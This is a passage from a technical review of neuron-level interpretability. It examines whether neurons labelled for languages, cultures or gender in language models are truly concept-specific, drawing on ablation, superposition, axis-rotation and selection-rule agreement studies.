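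In Gemma 3 12B, 8,087 neurons remained, less than 1% of the total. Yamamoto and colleagues selected them using questions about food, work and sport, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after removal, with the average for random neurons in brackets. Guessing would give 25% on the culture questions and 20% on the common-sense questions.

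| Model | Culture | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 (63.6) | 79.7 → 75.1 (79.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 → 35.8 (65.5) | 81.8 → 75.2 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 → 32.2 (57.8) | 76.7 → 52.0 (72.8) |

Accuracy on culture questions fell sharply in all three models, and the drop extended to topics that were not used to select the neurons. Accuracy also fell on short-answer questions in the local languages, from 51% to 43% in Gemma, so language cannot explain the result. In Llama, however, accuracy on common-sense questions fell almost as much as accuracy on culture questions.

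"Culture neurons" may still be the wrong name. The first control removes the entire question, so the subtraction does not filter out neurons that help the model understand a question and recall a fact. The common-sense test is a weak check for this because it covers general knowledge much more often than obscure facts. A set of equally difficult questions about chemistry or astronomy would show whether these neurons support cultural knowledge or factual recall in general. The individual scores are consistent with both possibilities. The highest-scoring neuron in Gemma contributed positively to only 29% of the questions that the model answered with confidence, and these were spread across topics and countries.

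Yamamoto and colleagues also selected neurons for single countries, and the damage from removing these neurons matched their labels better. In all six models, removing the China neurons reduced performance on questions about China more than on any of the other 15 groups. Removing the Mexico neurons affected questions about Mexico most in nearly every model, and Spain was usually among the next most affected groups. The link was weaker for Iran.

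However, their threshold for calling a neuron specific to a country was lenient. The neuron's score for that country had to be at least half a standard deviation above its average over all 16 countries. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an average neuron passes for about five countries. The strongest neuron for Iran also had high scores on questions about Azerbaijan, so a name such as "Iran and its neighbours" might describe it better.

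### Gender and gender stereotypes

In the cases so far, the confound came from the researchers' choice of texts, but with gender, the model itself may use the same neurons for gender and for gender stereotypes. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) separates two reasons why a model might predict "she". The pronoun follows from the meaning of "woman" in "the woman is nice, isn't" and from a stereotype about nurses in "the nurse is nice, isn't".

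Several earlier studies had looked for neurons behind gender bias and set them to zero to make models fairer. Veloso and Schütze did the same with prompts that asked for the gender of, say, a "nurturing person". They ranked neurons using integrated gradients, which raises each activation from zero to its actual value, in this case in 20 steps, and adds up the effect on the expected answer. This measures a neuron's influence on the answer, not its selectivity.

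Removing the top 50 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B reduced the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 68% to 47%, which would count as a success on a bias benchmark. It also reduced the probability of the correct answer on the factual prompts from 91% to 80%. The model had preferred the correct word on every factual prompt before the removal, and afterward it preferred a different word on about a tenth of them. Removing random neurons had no significant effect.

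Veloso and Schütze then tried to isolate the bias by removing only the neurons that ranked high for stereotypes but not for factual gender. This had a weaker effect, too weak to change the model's final answers. The influential neurons are therefore better described as "gender neurons" than as "bias neurons". Some separation is possible, since the stereotyped answers lost more probability than the factual ones. However, the factual answers may have been more robust only because the model was more confident in them.

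### When a correlate belongs to the concept

Defenders of the original names have a good reply, at least for languages. French consists largely of its words, which are strings of letters, and nobody can write a French text without them. A neuron that responds to French but not to any of its surface forms may therefore be impossible, and requiring one would set a standard by which people could not recognise French either.

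The reply works for vocabulary but not for every correlate. Whether a correlate is part of a concept can be tested by changing the correlate and checking whether the concept still applies. Hindi in Latin letters is still Hindi, and Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so script is not part of what makes a text Hindi or Serbian. Neither is topic. It is less clear which correlates are part of a culture. Yamamoto and colleagues treated country names as superficial but kept the names of dishes and sports, and someone could reasonably argue that knowing a country's dishes is a large part of knowing its culture.

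Measuring both properties at once would make the dispute less verbal. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, so a researcher can compare each language in each script. Suppose a neuron has these activation probabilities:

| | Devanagari | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Marathi | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Changing the script changes the firing rate by 0.485 on average, and changing the language changes it by 0.035. "Devanagari neuron" is therefore the right name for this invented neuron, although it would look like an excellent Hindi neuron in a study where Hindi was the only language in that script. Verma and colleagues recorded activations for both languages in both scripts, so they could publish such a table for every neuron they selected. These tables would be more informative than the overlap between two sets, because a neuron can drop out of a set even when its score has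 barely changed.

How much a wrong name matters depends on how someone uses the neurons. An engineer who wants a chatbot to answer in Hindi usually wants Devanagari too, so neurons that control the script may work well. The name misleads people when the language isn't written in its usual script. For example, someone who uses "Hindi neurons" to detect Hindi in text messages could miss much of it, because many people text in Hindi using Latin letters.

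## The case that the single neuron is the wrong unit

The objections so far are compatible with a concept having neurons of its own, whether that concept is French or the Devanagari script. Other researchers doubt this, arguing that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores it in very small networks.

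If this case is right, the natural unit is a direction. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in a space with n axes, one per neuron. A concept is a direction in that space, which need not line up with any axis. A neuron can then look selective for a concept merely because its axis is close to the concept's direction.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts: French, football and poetry. Three directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so the model spaces them 120 degrees apart. The table shows what each concept contributes to each neuron before the activation function.

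| Concept | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Football | 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Poetry | 255° | −0.26 | −0.97 |

Neuron 1 is above zero only for French, so it would score as a perfect French neuron on entropy, mean difference and margin. But this is because its axis happens to lie 15 degrees from the French direction, not because the model has reserved the neuron for French. In this layout, any axis within 30 degrees of a concept's direction fires on that concept alone. These zones, one around each of the three concepts, cover 180 of the 360 degrees, so half of all axes drawn at random would look like perfect detectors of a single concept.

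The label also fails when concepts occur together. A French text about football gives neuron 1 a value of 0.97 − 0.71 = 0.26. If the football concept is twice as strong, the value is −0.45 and the "French neuron" does not fire on a French text. This interference does little harm to a model as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

Two dimensions exaggerate how closely an axis is likely to align with a given direction by chance. In a space with thousands of axes, a random axis almost never lies close to that direction. In a layer of 11,008 neurons, the neuron nearest to a randomly placed direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.04 with it, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 a right angle. But even such weak alignment can be enough to make a neuron look selective. Suppose each neuron's mean activation differs between French and English, typically by half the neuron's standard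 deviation, and that these differences follow a normal distribution across the layer. The most selective neuron would then differ by about two standard deviations, which is roughly the d′ of 2 that Wu and colleagues measured for concept neurons on new data. The difference would be real, but the neuron would just be at the end of a continuous range.

### Where the axes matter

*Toy Models of Superposition* distinguishes layers whose axes are arbitrary from layers with a "privileged basis", where the architecture treats the axes differently from other directions. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input, have arbitrary axes. An engineer could rotate all of them and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and the model would produce the same outputs with different embedding axes.

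In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, by contrast, ReLU or SiLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the entries before that step would change what the model computes. This encourages features to align with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates a layer in which some neurons are monosemantic, representing one feature each, while others are polysemantic, representing several. So we can't tell from the architecture alone whether a model has neurons specific to French.

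### Image networks with and without selective units

Some of the first doubts about selective units came from image recognition. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network depends more on its selective units than on the others. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each unit's selectivity by taking the difference between its mean activity for its preferred class and its mean activity for all other classes, then dividing by the sum of the two means. The Monarch butterfly unit reached 0.92 on this measure. Then they set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

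On the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was also no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, a measure that is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

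These results are weaker evidence against specialisation than they seem, because the damage was summed over all classes. Removing a unit used only to recognise cats could ruin the recognition of cats and still barely change the total, since cats are one class in ten. The self-cross gap would have been a better measure. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues in which removing class-selective units did hurt particular classes, though not always the class that the unit preferred. Gains on other classes often masked these losses in the overall accuracy.

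Leavitt and Morcos also point out that several units may do the same job, in which case removing any one of them shows little. And ablation can only reveal what a finished network relies on, not whether it had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity of the units)

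A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. For each setting they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

A ResNet18 network trained on Tiny ImageNet photographs without the extra term had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity dropped by a factor of 20, almost to zero.

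A network can recognise classes without selective units. Suppose a unit has a mean activity of 0.6 for five of ten classes and 0.4 for the other five. Its selectivity is 0.10. Four such units, each splitting the classes differently, have 16 possible patterns, which is enough to tell ten classes apart if the noise is small.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the extra term could not penalise. They searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the simple account in which each class keeps its own clean direction, spread across several units, does not fit most of the network either.

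The experiment shows that these networks can do without selective units, but an ordinary network, which does have them, may still use them. The experiment also covers only image classifiers, as Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge, and a language model has to track much more than one label per input.

### Rotating the axes

The two-neuron example suggests a more direct test. A researcher multiplies a table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, by a random rotation matrix. Each new column is a mixture of all the neurons, but the distances between inputs stay the same. The researcher then scores the new columns the same way as the original ones. If the best neurons score no higher than the best new columns, the neurons are not special, because the same selection would have produced equally good "French neurons" from arbitrary mixtures.

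The test needs a score that can be compared before and after rotation, such as a correlation or a standardised difference in means. The share of tokens above zero isn't comparable, because a neuron after ReLU is often exactly zero, while a mixture of thousands of neurons almost never is.

Gurnee and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Pythia-1B. They compared the top 50 neurons in layers 1 to 4 with the top 50 axes of a random basis as detectors of particular compound words. The classifiers that used neurons generally had lower loss. They present compound words as a case of superposition, so even features that the model spreads over many neurons were easier to read from neurons than from random mixtures of neurons.

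De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, covering 12 language models from six families. They examined the vectors passed between layers rather than feed-forward neurons. No activation function acts on the entries of those vectors individually, so the architecture gives the axes little or no special role.

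One part of the study compared two models at a time on 627 sentences. It matched each axis of one model to the axis of the other whose values correlated with it most, then measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. On average, the original axes also correlated more strongly with linguistic features than random axes did, by 0.018 for grammatical correctness and by 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes sight, sound and other senses.

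De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It beat the original axes for every model and every target, and by a wide margin for linguistic features. A single rotation did as well on all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. This second result is less surprising given that a space with hundreds of axes has room to give each task its own.

The advantage of the original axes mostly comes from training. In five small Pythia models, it averaged 0.003 before training, not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* (Robinson and Bonner, 2025) also found that training matters in image models.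 It tested how well small subsets of axes predicted one person's brain responses to photographs. Among models with the same transformer architecture, those trained with captions or without labels relied more on particular axes than those trained to classify ImageNet.

The rotation results only partly support naming individual neurons. They rule out the strongest version of the objection, that axes are arbitrary. But as de Varda and colleagues stress, an axis can beat a random direction and still respond to several unrelated things. The difference in average correlation is also only 0.02, much smaller than the phrase "French neuron" suggests.

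### Evidence that feed-forward neurons are good units

There is a stronger case for treating feed-forward neurons as special than for the axes de Varda and colleagues tested, and recent work supports it. Researchers who accept superposition often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those directions. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In a task that required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded steps such as city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

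When Wu and colleagues clamped one selective neuron, the output got worse, but intervening along a direction across the whole population steered it. A concept that needs 100 neurons is far more concentrated than one spread over a whole layer, but none of those neurons has to respond only to that concept.

The strongest evidence for dedicated neurons comes from much simpler networks. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data. The inputs fell into 25 or 50 clusters, and each cluster had its own rule for how the correct output depended on one or three directions of the input. The training data did not include cluster labels, so to predict well, a network had to identify each input's cluster and apply that cluster's rule.

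For a cluster c with one predictive direction, they scored a neuron with input weights w by

S = √((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / |w|

where μ_c points to the centre of the cluster and v_c is the predictive direction, both of length one. They called a neuron specialised if S reached 0.9 for some cluster, which means that at least 81% of its squared weight lies in that cluster's two directions. A neuron split evenly between two clusters at right angles would reach only 0.71. In gated networks, both sets of input weights had to pass for the same cluster.

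Their null replaced the direction of each neuron's weights with a random one, but kept how much weight went to finding the cluster and how much to predicting the output. They repeated this 5,000 times for each trained network, and on average at most one neuron in four million reached 0.9.

The number before the slash is the percentage of active neurons that were specialised. The number after it is the percentage of those specialised neurons that fired mainly on their own cluster, meaning that more than half of the neuron's total squared activation came from that cluster.

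| Activation function | 25 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7 / 65.7 | 22.2 / 99.5 | 24.3 / 99.8 |
| GELU | 77.7 / 45.7 | 74.6 / 65.4 | 70.6 / 79.8 |
| ReGLU | 44.3 / 95.6 | 75.3 / 99.2 | 95.2 / 100 |
| SwiGLU | 57.7 / 71.8 | 39.9 / 68.9 | 63.1 / 56.7 |

Chance alignment between neurons and a cluster's directions cannot explain these figures. But specialised weights did not always produce specialised firing. With SwiGLU, which many current language models use, between 28% and 43% of the specialised neurons got at least half of their squared activation from other clusters.

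In every experiment in the table, the networks also had more than seven active neurons per cluster, whereas superposition is supposed to arise when features outnumber neurons. The results therefore show that ordinary training can produce dedicated neurons when neurons are plentiful. A language model may have to fit far more features than it has neurons, so the results don't show whether training would produce dedicated neurons there.

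### Two populations in one model

Language models may contain both kinds of neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compared feed-forward neurons across four families of language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. It paired neurons from two models if each was the other's closest match, measured by how strongly their activations correlated. Scrambling the positions in one model's text, which destroys any shared response, left only about 20 to 100 matches.

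The number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share of the total falls by more than half.

To measure selectivity, the study compared each neuron's output weights with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary, which gives one similarity s per token. It then calculated the excess kurtosis:

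mean of ((s − s̄) / σ)⁴ − 3

where s̄ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the similarities. The result is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few tokens stand far out from the rest. Among matched neurons the average rose with model size, while among the others it stayed near zero. A second measure, the kurtosis of the neurons' inputs, showed the same split.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also treats high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron stands for a single concept. It proposes that a neuron with low kurtosis may be a mixture of several directions that each have high kurtosis. If so, superposition happens in the unmatched neurons.

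However, kurtosis detects narrow concepts better than broad ones. A neuron that promoted a fifth of the vocabulary equally and had no effect on the rest would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.25. A neuron for a language with many tokens in the vocabulary could therefore be highly selective and still score near zero.

The matching itself may also explain the rise with model size. A neuron that mixes features in its own way is unlikely to have a close counterpart in another model, so matching tends to select clean neurons. A smaller share of neurons is matched in larger models, so the filter may be stricter there, which would raise the average even if neurons in general were no cleaner. Comparing the same top percentage of neurons at every size would show how much of the rise this explains.

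The researchers explain the split with a model of limited capacity. The importance of the feature of rank r is proportional to r^−β, and features compete for a fixed amount of clean representation per neuron. The most important features get neurons largely to themselves, and the rest share. The number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The observed powers correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but this is weak support for the model because β can be chosen to fit. The model also predicts that features with their own neurons become cleaner as language models grow. This prediction is more informative, and the kurtosis figures suggest it is correct.

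One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B shows how specialised such neurons can be. When the researchers used its activations to pick JavaScript functions from code in several languages, the picks had an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of picks that were correct with the share of JavaScript found. An unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random picks, apparently because it responded to web code more generally. GPT-2 trained on the matched neuron's picks predicted new JavaScript almost as well as GPT-2 trained on the true JavaScript files, with a perplexity of 3.02 against 3.01.

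The matched neurons also matter to the model as a group. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons had a match in GPT-2. Setting them to zero raised perplexity much more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers.

Within the same model, the single neuron may be the right unit for some concepts but not others. Both JavaScript neurons would have looked selective in a list of top activations, but only one could identify the language by itself. A 1% quota of "French neurons" could also contain both kinds, and checking which of them have a counterpart in an independently trained model would be a practical first step toward separating them.

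## Whether different rules find the same neurons

If a model has neurons dedicated to French, any reasonable selection rule should find most of them. If the rule creates the selectivity, each rule should select mostly different neurons. If French is a direction spread over many neurons, the rules should agree only on the few closest to that direction. But every rule would also select neurons that respond to accents instead of French, because accents set French apart however a researcher measures the difference. Disagreement between rules is therefore stronger evidence against specialisation than agreement is for it.

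### How much overlap to expect

Two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's neurons share about 1% of their members. Sets chosen by strongly related scores share more, but less than one might expect. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, their top 1% sets share about 13% of their neurons. With a correlation of 0.9, they share about 54%.

A single rule can also select different neurons when the data change. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* ran the margin rule separately on speech in eight languages and kept the top 0.5% of neurons each time. The Jaccard similarity between the sets for different languages was mostly below 0.10, though chance would give only about 0.0025. Across all neurons, the correlations between different languages' scores were mostly 0.10 to 0.25 in two models and up to about 0.6 in a third. The low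 overlap between the top neurons therefore understates how much the languages had in common.

### Early comparisons in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, questioned how researchers judged rankings of neurons. Researchers usually trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read a grammatical property such as tense from a word's internal vector. They used the probe to rank the vector's entries, or neurons, then trained the same probe on only the top entries. If it was still accurate, they considered the ranking good.

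Antverg and Belinkov tested the probe and the ranking separately. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, where each layer outputs 768 numbers per word, and ranked these numbers in three ways. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe. Another used a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each entry follows a bell curve and adds the most useful entry at each step. The third, Probeless, needs no probe and compares average values directly:

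r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

Here q(z) is an entry's average value on words with label z, such as past tense, and the sum runs over pairs of labels.

They then gave each probe all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random one, for 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In slightly more than half of these, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking. The Gaussian probe was particularly good at memorising arbitrary labels for words, so it could score well even with badly chosen entries. High accuracy therefore did not show that a ranking was good.

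In every combination, the three top-100 lists still shared more entries than expected by chance. Three random sets of 100 entries would share fewer than two on average. The linear ranking and Probeless usually overlapped most, which makes sense because both rank entries highly when they separate the labels.

Probeless had trailed the other two rankings in the probe tests, but it usually worked best when Antverg and Belinkov intervened on the model. They shifted each ranking's top entries from their average for one label towards their average for another, for example from masculine to feminine. In layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless entries for Spanish gender made the model predict the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while setting the same entries to zero never did. A ranking can thus be good at finding information about gender and less good at finding the entries that the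 model uses to express it.

Two years later, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, proposed judging methods by how well they agree with each other. They reasoned that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R: Probeless, the Gaussian probe, a method that measures how often high activations coincide with the concept, and three linear classifiers that differed only in how they penalised large weights. Lasso pushes most weights to zero, Ridge keeps them all small, and the elastic net combines both penalties.

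Only the most similar pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, though Fan and colleagues report that figure for the methods in general. In BERT, the elastic net's overlap was 66% with Probeless and 64% with Lasso. Ridge's overlap with any other method was at most 29%, and the Gaussian probe shared few neurons with the others. Even Probeless had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.27 with the other five methods, compared with 0.02 for random sets. For sets of equal size, 0.27 means sharing about two fifths of their neurons.

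The 64% agreement is weak evidence for specialisation because the elastic net includes the Lasso penalty. The 66% agreement is more informative, since Probeless only subtracts averages while the elastic net trains a classifier. But both methods favour entries whose average differs between words with and without the concept, and both used the same words. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" and outvote one that finds something different. This is a practical concern because three of the six voters are linear classifiers, although Ridge didn't agree with the other two.

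### Face-selective units before and after training

An untrained network is a useful comparison because some agreement between scores comes from their formulas and should appear there too. Any extra agreement in a trained network must come from what training changed.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity for units in VGG-16, an image-recognition network. One measure, the face selectivity index, requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other images. The others were d′, a t-test and the Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks. From the middle layers onward, the measures agreed more in a trained network than in an untrained one, and agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. This is some of the better evidence that agreement can reflect something learned. However, training may simply make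 responses to faces and other images differ more throughout a layer, which would increase agreement even if no unit was dedicated to faces.

The measures still gave different shares of face-selective units, up to 20% with the index and at most 3% with the others. Lado and Dobs also looked at kernels, groups of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. For kernels, d′ gave the highest share, up to 35%.

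None of the measures ranked kernels in the same order as the damage caused by removing them. The index came closest, with a rank correlation of only 0.29 in absolute value. Yet when Lado and Dobs used 96 kernels chosen by each measure to tell 100 people's faces apart, accuracy was nearly the same for all four. Different sets of kernels can evidently carry similar information. The paper does not report how well 96 random kernels would have done, so the similar accuracy may show only that information about faces is spread widely through the layer.

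### A rule that compares whole distributions

The entropy, mean-difference and margin rules all start from how often a neuron fires. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* introduced a different rule in September 2026, called DLN. It compares all of a neuron's gate values, including the negative ones. For each neuron, it works as follows:

1. Record the gate values on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages and make a histogram for each language.
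2. For every pair of languages, compute the overlap of the two histograms, S = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv, where p_k(v) is the density of value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.
3. Consider every way of dividing the languages into two clusters. Seven languages allow 63 divisions. For each one, find the highest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other, and keep the division where this number is lowest.
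4. Name the neuron after the smaller cluster, which may contain one language or several.
5. Select the neuron if the highest overlap between the clusters is no greater than a threshold.

Suppose there are only three languages, and a neuron has overlaps of 0.35 for French and Spanish, 0.20 for French and English, and 0.85 for Spanish and English. If French is separated from the other two, the highest overlap between the groups is 0.35. Both other divisions separate Spanish from English, so their highest overlap is 0.85. The rule therefore selects the first division and labels the neuron French, provided that 0.35 is below the threshold.

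In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap threshold was 0.40. At that overlap, someone who saw a single gate value could correctly guess which of two equally likely languages it came from 80% of the time. Because the threshold is a percentile, the rule would return neurons even for random groups of English articles. But the threshold would then be close to 1, showing readers that the groups barely differed.

DLN selected 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of two or three. The study then replaced the overlap with other measures of the distance between distributions. Three measures with a fixed maximum picked nearly the same single-language neurons, with Jaccard similarities of 0.92 to 0.99. Two measures that depend on the scale of the activations agreed less with the original selection, with similarities of 0.47 and 0.58.

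An invented example shows why scale matters. One neuron averages 0.1 on English and 0.2 on French, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its distributions hardly overlap. A second averages 1.0 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and its distributions overlap by about 80%. The Wasserstein distance, one of the two scale-dependent measures, is five times larger for the second neuron, although the first separates the languages much better. Even with the selection limited to the top 2,972 neurons under each scale-dependent measure, removing them raised the loss in their own language by an average of only 0.62 and 0.77, compared with 1.20 for DLN's neurons.

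The near-perfect agreement among bounded measures is weak evidence about the model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, matched DLN most closely, at 0.99. If two density curves cross only once, this distance equals one minus their overlap, so the two measures would rank neurons identically even in a model with no language neurons.

DLN's selection overlaps much less with the entropy rule's. The entropy rule selected 4,587 neurons in the same model, including only 989 of DLN's 2,972, or about a third. Chance would give about 30 shared neurons, so the two rules clearly detect something in common.

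The next table compares the two sets, with the entropy rule first and DLN second in each cell. The last two columns show how much the loss rose on Wikipedia text in the same language.

| Language | Neurons | Activations set to zero | Activations set to the other languages' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 / 188 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 1.47 |
| Chinese | 715 / 27 | 0.28 / 0.01 | 0.33 / 0.01 |
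| French | 822 / 780 | 0.12 / 0.30 | 0.14 / 1.21 |
| Spanish | 619 / 616 | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 442 / 199 | 0.41 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 1.66 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 / 915 | 0.24 / 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.61 |
| Japanese | 871 / 247 | 1.72 / 0.83 | 2.17 / 1.60 |

In the last column of the study's results, replacing the activations of DLN's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron on Wikipedia as doing the same to the entropy rule's neurons. Setting the neurons to zero instead gives a ratio of about 2.4, so roughly half of DLN's advantage depends on the replacement value. In a control, moving random neurons' activations by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013, so the size of the shift alone does not explain the damage.

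The Spanish row suggests that a minority of neurons may cause much of the damage. The replacement values for DLN's Spanish neurons average −0.01, yet using them did eleven times as much damage as using zero, so some of them must be far from zero. These values may belong to neurons that fire on other languages but not on Spanish, which the replacement would switch on in a Spanish text.

Depending on how neurons are labelled, a researcher could truthfully report that the model has hundreds of Chinese neurons or almost none. The entropy rule labelled 715 neurons Chinese. DLN found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and changing them had almost no effect. It also found 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese, and changing those raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24.

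### Why English seems to have so few neurons

Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. They speculated that English needs fewer neurons because it is the model's dominant language. Namazifard and Galke saw a similar pattern in four models, where English had fewer neurons than Persian or Danish. But they also used the entropy rule, so their counts would leave out any neurons that the rule misses.

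DLN's English neurons are an example of this blind spot. In Llama-3.1-8B, 70% of them had a negative average gate value on English text. The average across the whole set was 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, so most of these neurons are quieter on English. DLN labels them English neurons because English is the exception, just as the mean-difference rule labeled N4 with the one group on which it never fired. The entropy rule can't select a neuron like this. A neuron that fires equally often on six languages and never on English has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages.

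This also explains the difference between 0.01 and 1.47 in the table. Most of these neurons are already near zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little. Replacing their activations with the average from other languages adds signals that English text doesn't normally produce. The 1.47 increase in loss corresponds to a 4.3-fold rise in perplexity, so these signals clearly affect the model. But because the disruption comes from adding foreign signals, it doesn't show that the model needs these neurons for English. Most of them would be better called "not-English neurons".

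Steering experiments in the same study support this reading. To switch the output from English to another language, the researchers activated the target language's neurons and changed a set of English neurons. This worked 75% of the time with the English neurons that had negative averages, 15% with the 68 that had positive averages, and 1% with the entropy rule's 61. When they switched from another language to English, both positive sets (the 68 and the entropy rule's 61) worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 71% for the negative set.

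The two rules agree better about English than the totals of 61 and 188 suggest, because both find between 60 and 70 neurons that are active on English in particular. DLN also finds neurons that signal a departure from English, which fits Tang and colleagues' speculation that English is the model's default. Results from Qwen3-4B, which has a stronger focus on Chinese, offer a further hint. Its most common shared cluster involving English was English with Chinese, two languages that share neither a script nor a family but both dominate its training. Still, the number of English neurons is poor evidence of how many neurons a model needs for English, because the model can use neurons that also serve other languages.

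In ablations by Wu and colleagues, the effect of removing English neurons depended on how the neurons were ranked. With the gradient-based ranking, removing them hurt English significantly more than Chinese in five of 17 models. With the activation-based ranking, it did so in seven of nine, so the result changed in at least two models.

Three features of this experiment make it hard to conclude that English neurons are absent from the 12 models. Wu and colleagues set activations to zero, which has little effect on neurons whose activations are already near zero on English text. They had only 12 test sentences per language, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also compared only two languages, so a neuron that responds to Latin letters could count as an English neuron. This was less likely in Tang and colleagues' study, which also compared English with French, Spanish, Vietnamese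 and Indonesian, all written in Latin letters.

A difference in a neuron's rank between scores may itself be informative. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scores, some of them gradient-based, and concluded that a score should use both a neuron's activation and the prediction's sensitivity to it. Activation and sensitivity are different properties, so a neuron can rank high on one and low on the other without contradiction.

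### When rules share their input

Agreement between rules is a useful sign of which neurons matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 989 neurons that both DLN and the entropy rule selected did about nine times as much damage per neuron as those that only the entropy rule selected. The shared neurons also barely affected other languages. Agreement was less useful for narrowing down DLN's selection. The shared neurons did 1.8 times as much damage per neuron as those that only DLN selected in Llama-3.1-8B, and slightly less in SmolLM3-3B.

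But this agreement can't show that the neurons' names are right. Both rules used gate values on text in each language's usual script, so both would select a neuron that responds to French accent marks. The large Chinese–Japanese cluster may be a similar case, because the two languages share many characters.

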